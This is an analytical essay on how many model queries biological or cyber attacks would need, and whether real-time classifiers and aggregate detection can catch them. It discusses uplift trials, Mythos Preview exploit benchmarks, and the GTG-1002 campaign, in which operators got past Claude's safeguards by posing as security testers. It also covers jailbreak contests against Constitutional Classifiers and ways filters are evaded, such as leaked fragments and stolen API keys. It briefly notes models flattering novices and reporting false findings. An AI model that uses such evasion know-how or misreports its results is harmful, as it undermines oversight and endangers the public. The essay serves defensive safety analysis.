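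The evidence that models lack this skill has weakened. In 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions meant to test hands-on knowledge. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Anthropic reports that experts averaged 22.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent. Götting suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

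In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also discuss past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The explosive example shows that a determined person can manage difficult practical work, but it is uncertain how far this applies to living organisms, which can fail to grow for reasons that are hard to trace.

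However, a high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice can act on the answers. The novice has to notice when something goes wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the correction. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to test their models in this area, the models tended to speed up experts' research but confuse novices, who got flattery, too little detail and poor strategic advice. Novices also can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and checking them takes more queries.

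The number of queries needed depends on how far text can replace practical skill. If written instructions can replace it, a good enough plan might be all a novice needs, and they could get it in a few messages. If a model can help with practical skill only by responding to each problem as it comes up, a novice would need many queries. If text can't convey the skill at all, no number of queries will make a novice dangerous, and the risk comes from people who already have the skill and may want only one or two answers. Anthropic's estimate of dozens of queries fits the second case best, so it could be wrong if hands-on skill matters much less or much more than the company thinks.

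### When a few answers might be enough

Anthropic has said its estimate could be wrong because a non-expert might use a model to draw up a detailed plan in a short period, then spend months carrying it out without asking anything more. In both 2025 and 2026 the company wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on this. It believes that persistent users are far more likely to benefit, and in 2025 it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, a choice that also shaped its safety standard. It is less confident in its safeguards against brief use, but still expects them to reduce the risk, because its classifiers aim to block brief requests too and many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

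A single planning session might still contain dozens of queries. Someone who sent 40 messages in an afternoon would fit Anthropic's estimate of the number of queries but not its assumption about the time they would take. A real-time classifier would have 40 chances to block an answer, so this user would be much easier to stop than someone who asked one question.

Zvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained use is probably more dangerous, but objects that weapons projects have bottlenecks. A given attacker may face only one of these, or a small fixed set, so a single interaction could make a large difference. He also rejects the argument from poor strategic judgement, because an attacker may already have a strategy and be held up by a tactical problem or a missing fact.

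An answer that is almost worthless to a novice can be decisive for a skilled group. Suppose a project has ten obstacles and a novice has an even chance of overcoming each one. The chance of overcoming all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent, and an answer that removes one obstacle raises it to only 0.2 per cent. Now suppose a skilled group is certain to overcome nine of the obstacles but has a 1 per cent chance with the tenth. An answer that removes the tenth raises the group's overall chance from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. In practice, one answer rarely removes an obstacle completely.

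Both sides can therefore cite Aum Shinrikyo. The cult faced obstacles at several stages, which suggests it would have needed to ask a long series of questions, but by 1995 it had the weapon and lacked a good way to use it. Transformer raises the possibility that current models, which are already good at some kinds of logistics, would have helped. The cult would still have had to carry out the better plan, and might have run into further problems. The case shows that a group can come very close to causing mass deaths with one major obstacle left, but not that a single answer would have removed that obstacle.

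Better models could also reduce the number of queries for everyone. At the start of 2024, Greenblatt expected a long exchange mainly because models could not answer very broad questions well. Anthropic has since tested AI agents on long virology tasks from beginning to end, including both workflow design and laboratory procedures. With five attempts allowed, its best results by February 2026 were 0.89 on one task and 0.91 on another. The company treats 0.8 as the mark of a model that needs stronger safeguards, and models in its less protected group had reached only 0.76 and 0.64. These scores show that a model can now turn one instruction into work that might once have taken a long conversation, but they cover only written and computational work, not whether a person could follow the results successfully in a laboratory.

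Specialised biological software may follow the same course. Tools that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones are powerful but hard for outsiders to use. A writer for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein she half remembered in one of their databases and got lost in the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people will soon ask an AI agent such questions, and the agent will run a set of these tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Most of the tools are also open-source, so people can run them on their own computers without an AI company counting their queries.

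### What the trials measured

Anthropic's planning trial comes closest to testing short-term help. Participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but no Claude model, and others had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25 per cent on average. The group with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 63 per cent, give or take 13 points, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the control score. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42 per cent, or 1.7 times the control score.

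The Opus 4 trial shows that a model can greatly improve a novice's plan in two days, far less than the weeks or months in Anthropic's estimate. That makes the single-session scenario harder to dismiss. However, every participant still ran into critical failures, and a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work, because a plan with one fatal mistake might earn most of the marks and still be useless.

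Opus 4 fell short of Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, but the company gave the model stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Anthropic now saves these expensive trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt, so it has no comparable score for Opus 4.6, for which the question of short-term help is more pressing.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks in a real laboratory. Participants had help from either a leading mid-2025 large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or the internet without AI. The researchers registered their design in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Earlier hands-on studies of LLMs were rare, and most were short or had no more than ten participants.

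Of the participants with a model, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. This is the best public evidence that access to a chatbot does not quickly make a beginner competent in the laboratory, and it supports people who stress the importance of tacit knowledge.

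But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. A standard approximation then gives a 95 per cent range for the model's effect from about nine percentage points worse to about six points better. A six-point gain would nearly have doubled the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable public trial seems to have tested the much stronger models released since.

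Both trials also report averages, which may be the wrong measure. Anthropic's August report cited a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Zvi is not very worried by a figure like that, because AI will speed up almost all mental work. He worries more about extreme acceleration, and most of all about AI enabling people to do something they otherwise couldn't do at all. If a model made one participant in a hundred capable of the whole project and didn't help the other 99, the average would hardly change.

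Both trials compared people who had a model with people who did not. Neither varied the number of queries, and no published trial appears to have done so. Counting the messages participants chose to send would not reliably show how much extra queries help. People who are stuck may ask more questions, which would make heavy use look useless. Determined people may also ask more, but they may work harder too, which would make heavy use look more helpful than it is.

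A proper test would randomly assign people to, say, one query, ten queries or as many as they liked, and give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. If success rates were like those in the laboratory trial, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6 to 12 per cent. That is more than twice as many as Hong and colleagues had in total. Researchers could use fewer people by testing a single step instead of a whole project. If the participants were experts, this would also be closer to the case of an expert who lacks one piece.

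### Experts and new weapons

The most widely quoted estimate, dozens of queries, applies only to what Anthropic calls non-novel weapons, and to attackers with limited resources and a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. Most of the biosecurity researchers Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers. The article's example is a disgruntled virologist, who would be more likely than an untrained person to succeed with a model's help. Experts, whom the estimate leaves out, would probably need the fewest queries because they know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and can often fix small errors without help.

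Anthropic treats novel weapons as a separate threat. These are agents deliberately engineered to be worse than anything seen so far, and the company thinks they are substantially harder to make than known ones. It is mainly concerned here with moderately well-resourced programmes, including teams with expert support. It compares a sufficiently capable model to a team of world-class scientists who help with hypotheses, design and repeated improvement. That sounds like a long collaboration, but in February Anthropic did not say how many queries it would take, and it described the whole threat model as inherently uncertain.

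In tests, experts who worked with Opus 4.6 for two days generally found that it sped up and broadened their research, but it did not consistently produce new biological insights. It also invented citations and often failed to tell promising ideas from implausible ones. In a related trial, experts wrote reports on novel biological work. Some reports alarmed some of the assessors, but none alarmed all of them. If specialists can't agree on which ideas are dangerous, an automated filter will probably struggle to detect a single dangerous answer.

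A stronger model can contribute more in one session, as Opus 5 did with the orthopoxvirus grant application. By August Anthropic had concluded that its models might give significant uplift to the kinds of people it worries could develop novel weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also changed its threshold for this threat from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model that gave an expert team one decisive idea would help the team significantly without replacing its expertise.

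Anthropic warns that experts can also use a model heavily and leave few signs of misuse if they disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A team might send thousands of messages in a year, nearly all of them the same as a legitimate laboratory's, with perhaps two or three that would alarm a specialist. Detection depends on those two or three, so a correct estimate of how much help a project needs can still greatly overstate the number of chances to catch it.

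### Why chemical attacks may be easier to catch

Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic. A contagious disease can spread around the world from one release, but a chemical weapon harms only the people exposed to it. Anthropic expects that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to do catastrophic damage, and that the authorities would have chances to detect them before the total harm became that large. The company intends to keep examining chemical threats.

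These extra chances would come much more from the attacks themselves than from the attacker's use of a model. Someone who has learned how to make a weapon can make it again without asking anything new, so ten attacks may not take many more queries than one. An AI company that missed the original request might see nothing further, and detection would be left to the police.

The argument also depends on how much harm counts as catastrophic. Anthropic compares the damage it has in mind to that of COVID-19, and an attack like Aum Shinrikyo's in 1995 is far below that level. Even when attackers need repeated attacks to cause catastrophic harm, the first could kill many people before anyone had a reason to investigate. Nobody has published an estimate of how many queries one such attack would take.

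## How many queries would serious cyber harm take?

One published estimate for cybercrime is far higher than the figures for biology. In the same 2024 post, Greenblatt suggested that a company that wanted to keep cybercrime damage under $100 million might only need to keep criminal queries under about 100,000. That allows an average of $1,000 of damage per query.

The estimate assumes that AI mostly makes ordinary hacking cheaper. Greenblatt argued that thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so models add to the damage by lowering the cost of the work unless they are far better than these people. A model that drafts a fraudulent email, for example, saves a criminal a few minutes. Each such saving matters little, but many can add up to serious harm, so damage grows with use.

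Greenblatt's safeguards depend on how many queries serious cyber harm takes. He doubted that a company could keep hacking skills out of its main model, and without identity checks the people it banned could come back. He suggested that the company estimate the total number of criminal queries, guess at the damage, and start checking identities if the damage reached some threshold. This applies aggregate detection to a whole service instead of one account, so the company wouldn't need to catch any particular criminal.

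### When one flaw is enough

Exploiting a single flaw in widely used software can cause far more than $1,000 of damage. In June 2017, attackers tampered with the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malware that spread partly through a flaw in Windows. It disrupted ports, factories and hospitals in several countries, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, a hundred times Greenblatt's limit. An exploit for the Windows flaw had leaked online two months earlier, so the attackers did not have to discover the flaw.

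Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, give a smaller but more exact example. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested AI models on 12 contracts that thieves had recently robbed. In a simulation with eight attempts at each contract, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stole from all 12, taking $35 million in total, or about $365,000 per attempt. All 12 had flaws already known to be profitable, so a search of ordinary contracts would bring in much less per attempt.

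An average also hides how the damage is distributed. If 100,000 queries cause $1,000 of damage each, the total is $100 million, and it is the same if one query causes all the damage and the rest cause none. A company that counts criminal queries would see trouble building up in the first case but would get no warning in the second.

### How often the models of 2026 succeed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, so they could start fixing important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser.

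Their method requires little work from the user. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and give the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model then reads the code, tests its guesses and writes a report without further help. The researchers run many copies of the model and assign each one a different file.

In about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be. In several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, the model found several important flaws for about $10,000. On FreeBSD, another operating system, it scanned hundreds of files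 in several hours and produced a complete exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a vulnerable server.

The number of runs an attacker needs depends heavily on the starting point. Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software may take hundreds of runs, but exploiting a published flaw may take only one or two. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and let it choose the 40 that looked most exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

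Two benchmarks led by university researchers also start from known flaws. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and also gives the model the published patch. ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with some common defences switched off. The table compares Mythos Preview with the earlier Opus 4.6 and includes the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network.

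| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 runs on some 1,000 open-source projects | Full control of 10 targets | None |
| 40 known Linux flaws | More than half exploited | Not reported |
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws, up to six tries each | 21 | 0 |
| ExploitGym: 898 known flaws, two hours each | 157 | 15 |
| Simulated company network, 10 attempts | 3 full takeovers | 0 |

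Outsiders cannot yet check most of Anthropic's findings, because the company withholds the details until the software's developers fix the flaws. Security contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent.

The network results come from the AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

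That network was small and weakly defended, so the institute built harder ones. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In the December results given in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, the speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

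### Does Greenblatt's assumption still hold?

Greenblatt's estimate depends on models not being far better than human hackers, and the evidence on this is mixed. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview relies on well-understood techniques, as most human experts do. But it took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Occasionally its advantage went beyond speed. Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, had discussed a plan for one exploit with another specialist, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying that the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly".

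But a model can undermine the estimate without surpassing the best human experts. Few people who hack for pay can write an exploit for a modern operating system. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for one in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning. The model gives someone like that a new ability, beyond cutting the cost of existing work, and a single use of it could cause far more than $1,000 of damage.

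A query also produces much more work than it did when Greenblatt wrote. If each of 100,000 queries produced 20 hours of expert labour, as a successful run on the institute's first network does, the total would be 2 million hours, or nearly 1,200 working years. His limit would therefore be far too high for instructions to agents, even if AI only made ordinary hacking cheaper.

The number of queries a project needs falls as models learn to handle longer tasks. The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a tight limit on computing, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An attacker who had to divide a 20-hour operation into pieces of that size would need to give 75 instructions and check the result of each. Mythos Preview can sometimes complete the whole operation from a single instruction. In February 2026 the institute estimated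 that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models at this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic still offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations, but that policy does not restrict what other developers release.

### One instruction, thousands of model calls

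When a person uses a chatbot, one query normally leads to one answer. An agent works in a loop. The user gives an instruction, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. A program carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next action. Each pass through the loop is a separate model call, and the loop can run for hours without further input from the user.

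A single query can therefore leave a very long record. ExploitBench allows 300 turns per exploit attempt. The AI Security Institute allows each attack on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is roughly 75 million English words. Someone who sends only one instruction a month may still use a large number of turns and tokens.

This gives detectors many more chances. A real-time classifier that flags only 1 per cent of the calls in a harmful run would still have a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one call out of 300, if its misses were independent. But harmless runs are just as long. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per call, the classifier would also flag at least one call in 26 per cent of harmless 300-call runs. A company would have to judge the run as a whole, because one flagged call would not be good evidence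 against a user.

The misses are also likely to be correlated, as they are across separate queries. An attacker who gets past the model's safeguards at the start by claiming that the work is an authorised security test doesn't have to get past them again at every step, and the same claim may cause the classifier to miss the attack.

When someone misuses an agent, the extra time the work takes may be what helps the company most. A chatbot can answer a dangerous question in seconds, but if an agent takes several hours to develop an exploit, the company can stop it partway through. Besides the user's own words, the record includes the files the model opened, the results of its commands and often the addresses of the machines it contacted, so a reviewer may be able to tell an attack on a real company from a test on a laboratory copy.

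However, a company can't tell much about an agent's user from high volume alone, because programmers who use agents for ordinary work also generate thousands of calls. A long run also doesn't create an account history, so a company that waits for flags on several different days will not act against someone who runs one agent for one afternoon.

The user's purpose may not be clear from the record either. Security engineers write exploits to find out which flaws to fix first. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable from reading the code, because operating systems usually have a defence against flaws of that type. They learned that the defence did not apply only when the model wrote an exploit. A criminal working on an isolated copy of the same software could ask for the same exploit in the same words.

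Attackers can also hide a long record of queries among someone else's activity. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers' software access to an AI company's models. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with the owners' use. No company keeps a record when attackers run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute does not claim that open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview.

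### An espionage campaign that ran for too long

The best-documented real attack using AI agents involved a high volume of queries. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

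The operators built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours taking data from a database and sorting it, and the human's part took 5 to 20 minutes.

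Anthropic estimates that humans had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, or 120 to 180 in the whole operation if each target counts as one campaign. At the operation's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day.) Anthropic did not publish the total number of requests, but at two per second Claude would make 7,200 in an hour, which is 40 to 60 times the estimated number of human decisions in the whole operation.

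Judging the requests one at a time did not stop the group. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and each small task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

GTG-1002 is good evidence that aggregate detection can catch a capable, well-funded group. But the group had already broken into several organisations by the time it was caught, which shows the risk of relying on this kind of detection. Anthropic hasn't said how long the operation had been running or how many requests it had made before it was detected, so outsiders can't work out how small a campaign would have escaped. The company later said it was developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

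Claude's mistakes probably made the campaign longer. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model would need fewer corrections, which would leave fewer queries to detect.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, worked in the same way. It found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models in the preceding months, so all these attackers were using weaker models.

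### The user who needs one exploit

Suppose a skilled intruder needs an exploit for one known flaw and can do everything else without AI. The intruder sends an instruction, waits a few hours and downloads the result. The AI company can't see the intruder choose victims, break in or steal data. It has only one run in which to notice the misuse, whereas Anthropic had around 30 attacks in which to notice GTG-1002.

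The hacktivist of 2026 came close to this. In a single session, the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The exploit then worked against at least four victims. If the hacktivist had stopped using Claude at that point, Anthropic would have had only that session to find, under a stolen key. But the hacktivist went on to use AI agents for reconnaissance, reviewing code and collecting data from victims, which left a much longer trail.

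Groups that look for new flaws also make many queries, at least with the models they have used so far. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock. One of the group's automated systems made thousands of calls to a single analysis tool and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Even with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs. Attackers who start from a published flaw are harder to detect by volume. The results for known Linux flaws suggest that they may need only one or two runs.

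An attacker could leave an even shorter record by asking a chatbot to explain the one remaining obstacle in an otherwise complete exploit. This would take a single query, so the company would again have only one message to judge.

### From an exploit to large damage

An exploit works only against machines that run the flawed software in a vulnerable configuration, and often only for someone who already has access to them. The Linux exploits that Mythos Preview wrote allow a person with an ordinary account on a computer to take full control of it. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. The AI Security Institute's first simulated network also gave models access at the start, so its results do not measure how often a model could break in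 from outside.

Attackers often have easier ways in than using an exploit. Anthropic studied criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, and found that most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. An exploit would have added little to those attacks. Exploits matter more against a well-defended target whose staff protect their passwords, but such a target also has people and software watching for intruders.

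Delivery is difficult against such a target. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, so an exploit that works half the time can be much less valuable than one that always works. Many published success rates come from easier conditions. For example, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, but in a test version without the barrier that normally separates the browser from the rest of the computer. The institute's early simulations did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

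After breaking in, the attacker still has to find valuable data or systems, move between machines, and steal, extort or destroy. This is slow work, and the attackers in Anthropic's cases used Claude for much of it. Anthropic considers this whole sequence a greater risk than writing exploits. If Anthropic is right, most intruders will want to keep using a model after they have an exploit, and the number of queries they send will continue to expose many of them. Attackers would not need to keep using a model if they had enough staff to do the remaining work themselves, or if they released malware that spreads on its own, as NotPetya did.

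Patching eventually makes an exploit useless, but it can take a long time. In April 2026, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the possible flaws Mythos Preview had found. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for more than three months earlier. Carlini and colleagues say turning a published patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and models now do it much faster. They advise organisations to install updates automatically and treat security fixes as urgent.

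Patching also lets an AI company limit the harm from misuse it detects late, which it couldn't do with a biological weapon. If the company discovers a week later that someone has used its model to exploit an unknown flaw, it can't undo the exploit, but it can tell the software's maker which flaw to fix. The warning is less useful when the flaw is already public and the attacker is trying to exploit it before users install the patch.

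## Can a filter catch a single dangerous request?

When there is no pattern to find, a company has to stop a dangerous answer while the model is writing it. Only the model's own refusals and the real-time classifier can do that, and the classifier stops many more answers than refusals do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using messages that testers had written to get past one of Anthropic's early filters. A Claude model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them. That figure is probably low because the testers had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Training the model to refuse lowered the rate only to 14 per cent. A classifier for incoming messages brought it down to 2 per cent, and a second one for the model's answers lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

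For a single query, the filter needs the 95 per cent recall calculated earlier, even on requests worded to deceive it.

### How the classifiers judge a message

Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. One part lists forbidden content, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. Another lists allowed content, such as high-school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. A model without safety training writes example questions and answers for both parts. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples and applies known jailbreaks to them, so the classifiers also learn from disguised requests. It trains language models on all these examples to tell the two kinds of content apart. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

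The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's message before the model answered. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

When a filter stops an answer partway, the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after some harmful text had come out in 1.17 per cent of them. A fragment could be enough for someone who needs one fact, though it is of little use to someone who needs 50 complete answers. A programming error can also let text through. During one contest, a mistake let participants read up to 128 more tokens, about 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal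 jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues discovered the error.

### The public challenge

Anthropic held two contests against early versions of these filters. The second was open to the public and had eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a rubric listing details that an unrestricted model usually gives. Participants had to reach a passing score on each question.

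Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that they needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Their methods did not carry over easily from one question to the next. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

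This is strong evidence that the filter hinders sustained misuse. A novice who needs dozens of answers would have to do what the four did and then keep going. If every new question took three hours, three dozen would take more than 100 hours, and the filter would flag many failed attempts. The four were also skilled, and a grader told them when they had succeeded, whereas a real attacker would have to work out whether an answer was right.

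The evidence is much weaker for misuse that needs only one answer, because 339 people got at least that far, though very few got all eight answers. Anthropic's report does not give the number of people who tried the first question and failed, so the success rate is unknown. It also does not give the time the successful people took.

An attacker's own question might be harder or easier than the first one in the challenge. Difficulty varied widely in the earlier contest, in which Sharma and colleagues gave invited participants ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total and submitted 113 jailbreak reports. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Nobody got answers to all ten, even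 at half the detail. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues used that participant's record to estimate how much the filter reduces uplift. They imagined a project with N steps, all of which have to succeed. With full help from a model, each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and with half the detail it has a 50 per cent chance. An attacker facing the filter gets full help on 60 per cent of steps and half the detail on the rest, so the average chance per step is:

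0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The researchers found that the filter makes success about 100,000 times less likely over 50 steps. But if the attacker needs help with only one step, the filter lowers the chance of success from 95 to 77 per cent. Nearly all of the protection comes from the attacker having to succeed repeatedly.

Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. They are deliberately pessimistic about the filter, treating every attacker as equal to the best participant, and they assume that all steps are equally hard and independent of each other. A typical attacker with one question would do worse than 77 per cent, but the contests don't show how much worse.

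### What the answers lost

The answers that people extracted in the public challenge were usually less detailed than an unrestricted model's. Averaged over the eight questions, the answers that passed scored about 69 per cent as many rubric points as the unrestricted model's. The gap was largest on the sixth question, where they scored 6.0 points against the unrestricted model's 9.6. On the second question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4.

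Much of this gap may come from the contest's rules. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to improve an answer after that. On six of the eight questions, the average score was within 0.2 points of the passing mark, as expected if people stopped as soon as they could. Someone who wanted only one answer could keep working on it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, first without a jailbreak and then with each of two jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier filter. It answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a jailbreak, 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. So a jailbreak can badly damage a model's reasoning, but the amount varies, and the researchers think attackers could probably find methods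 that do less.

Anthropic also tested whether a jailbroken model could help novices write a plan for acquiring a virus. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups. One had only the internet, one had an unrestricted model, and one had a protected model with a jailbreak developed by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally damaging.

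Lost detail in an answer hinders novices more than experts. An expert who lacks one piece of information can fill in routine details and ask again if the answer makes no sense.

### What the coverage figures measured

In May 2025, before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its new biological classifiers on five sets of material. A request counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer.

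| Test set | What it measured | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting questions for virologists | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's uplift trial | Requests from people planning a simulated biological attack | 100% |
| Known jailbreaks | About 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Earlier contest entries | Jailbreaks that had drawn at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer | 98.3% |

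The first two figures are not estimates of recall, because WMDP and the virology test leave out the most dangerous questions to avoid spreading harmful knowledge, and Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to block everything in them. Still, more than a quarter of the virology questions got past the classifiers, and a trained person with one obstacle left might well ask something similar.

The uplift trial contained the most realistic requests, but its participants presumably had no filter to get past and so no reason to hide what they were doing. The 100 per cent figure therefore shows that the classifiers recognise an openly dangerous conversation.

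The last two figures come closest to recall against someone who is trying to evade the filter. Both are above the 95 per cent needed for a single query, but both use old attacks. About 30 of the 10,000 disguised questions got through, and so did 1.7 per cent of the contest entries, without anyone adapting them to the new classifiers. A person who could try things out and see what failed would probably do better. (Anthropic's previous system blocked 93.1 per cent of the contest entries, so the new one was a clear improvement.)

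Anthropic can also train its classifiers on known jailbreaks. In one experiment, engineers generated variations on the attacks from the first half of a contest and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks from the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though checking and releasing one can take days. By February 2026, Anthropic had found that fixing the jailbreaks its testers reported took longer than it had hoped.

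### The filters of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have since rebuilt the system. The old output classifier read the model's answer without the question, so it could misjudge text that made sense only in context. The new classifier reads both together. The researchers also added a linear probe as a first stage, which takes less compute than the classifier. It checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the protected model computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, the classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores.

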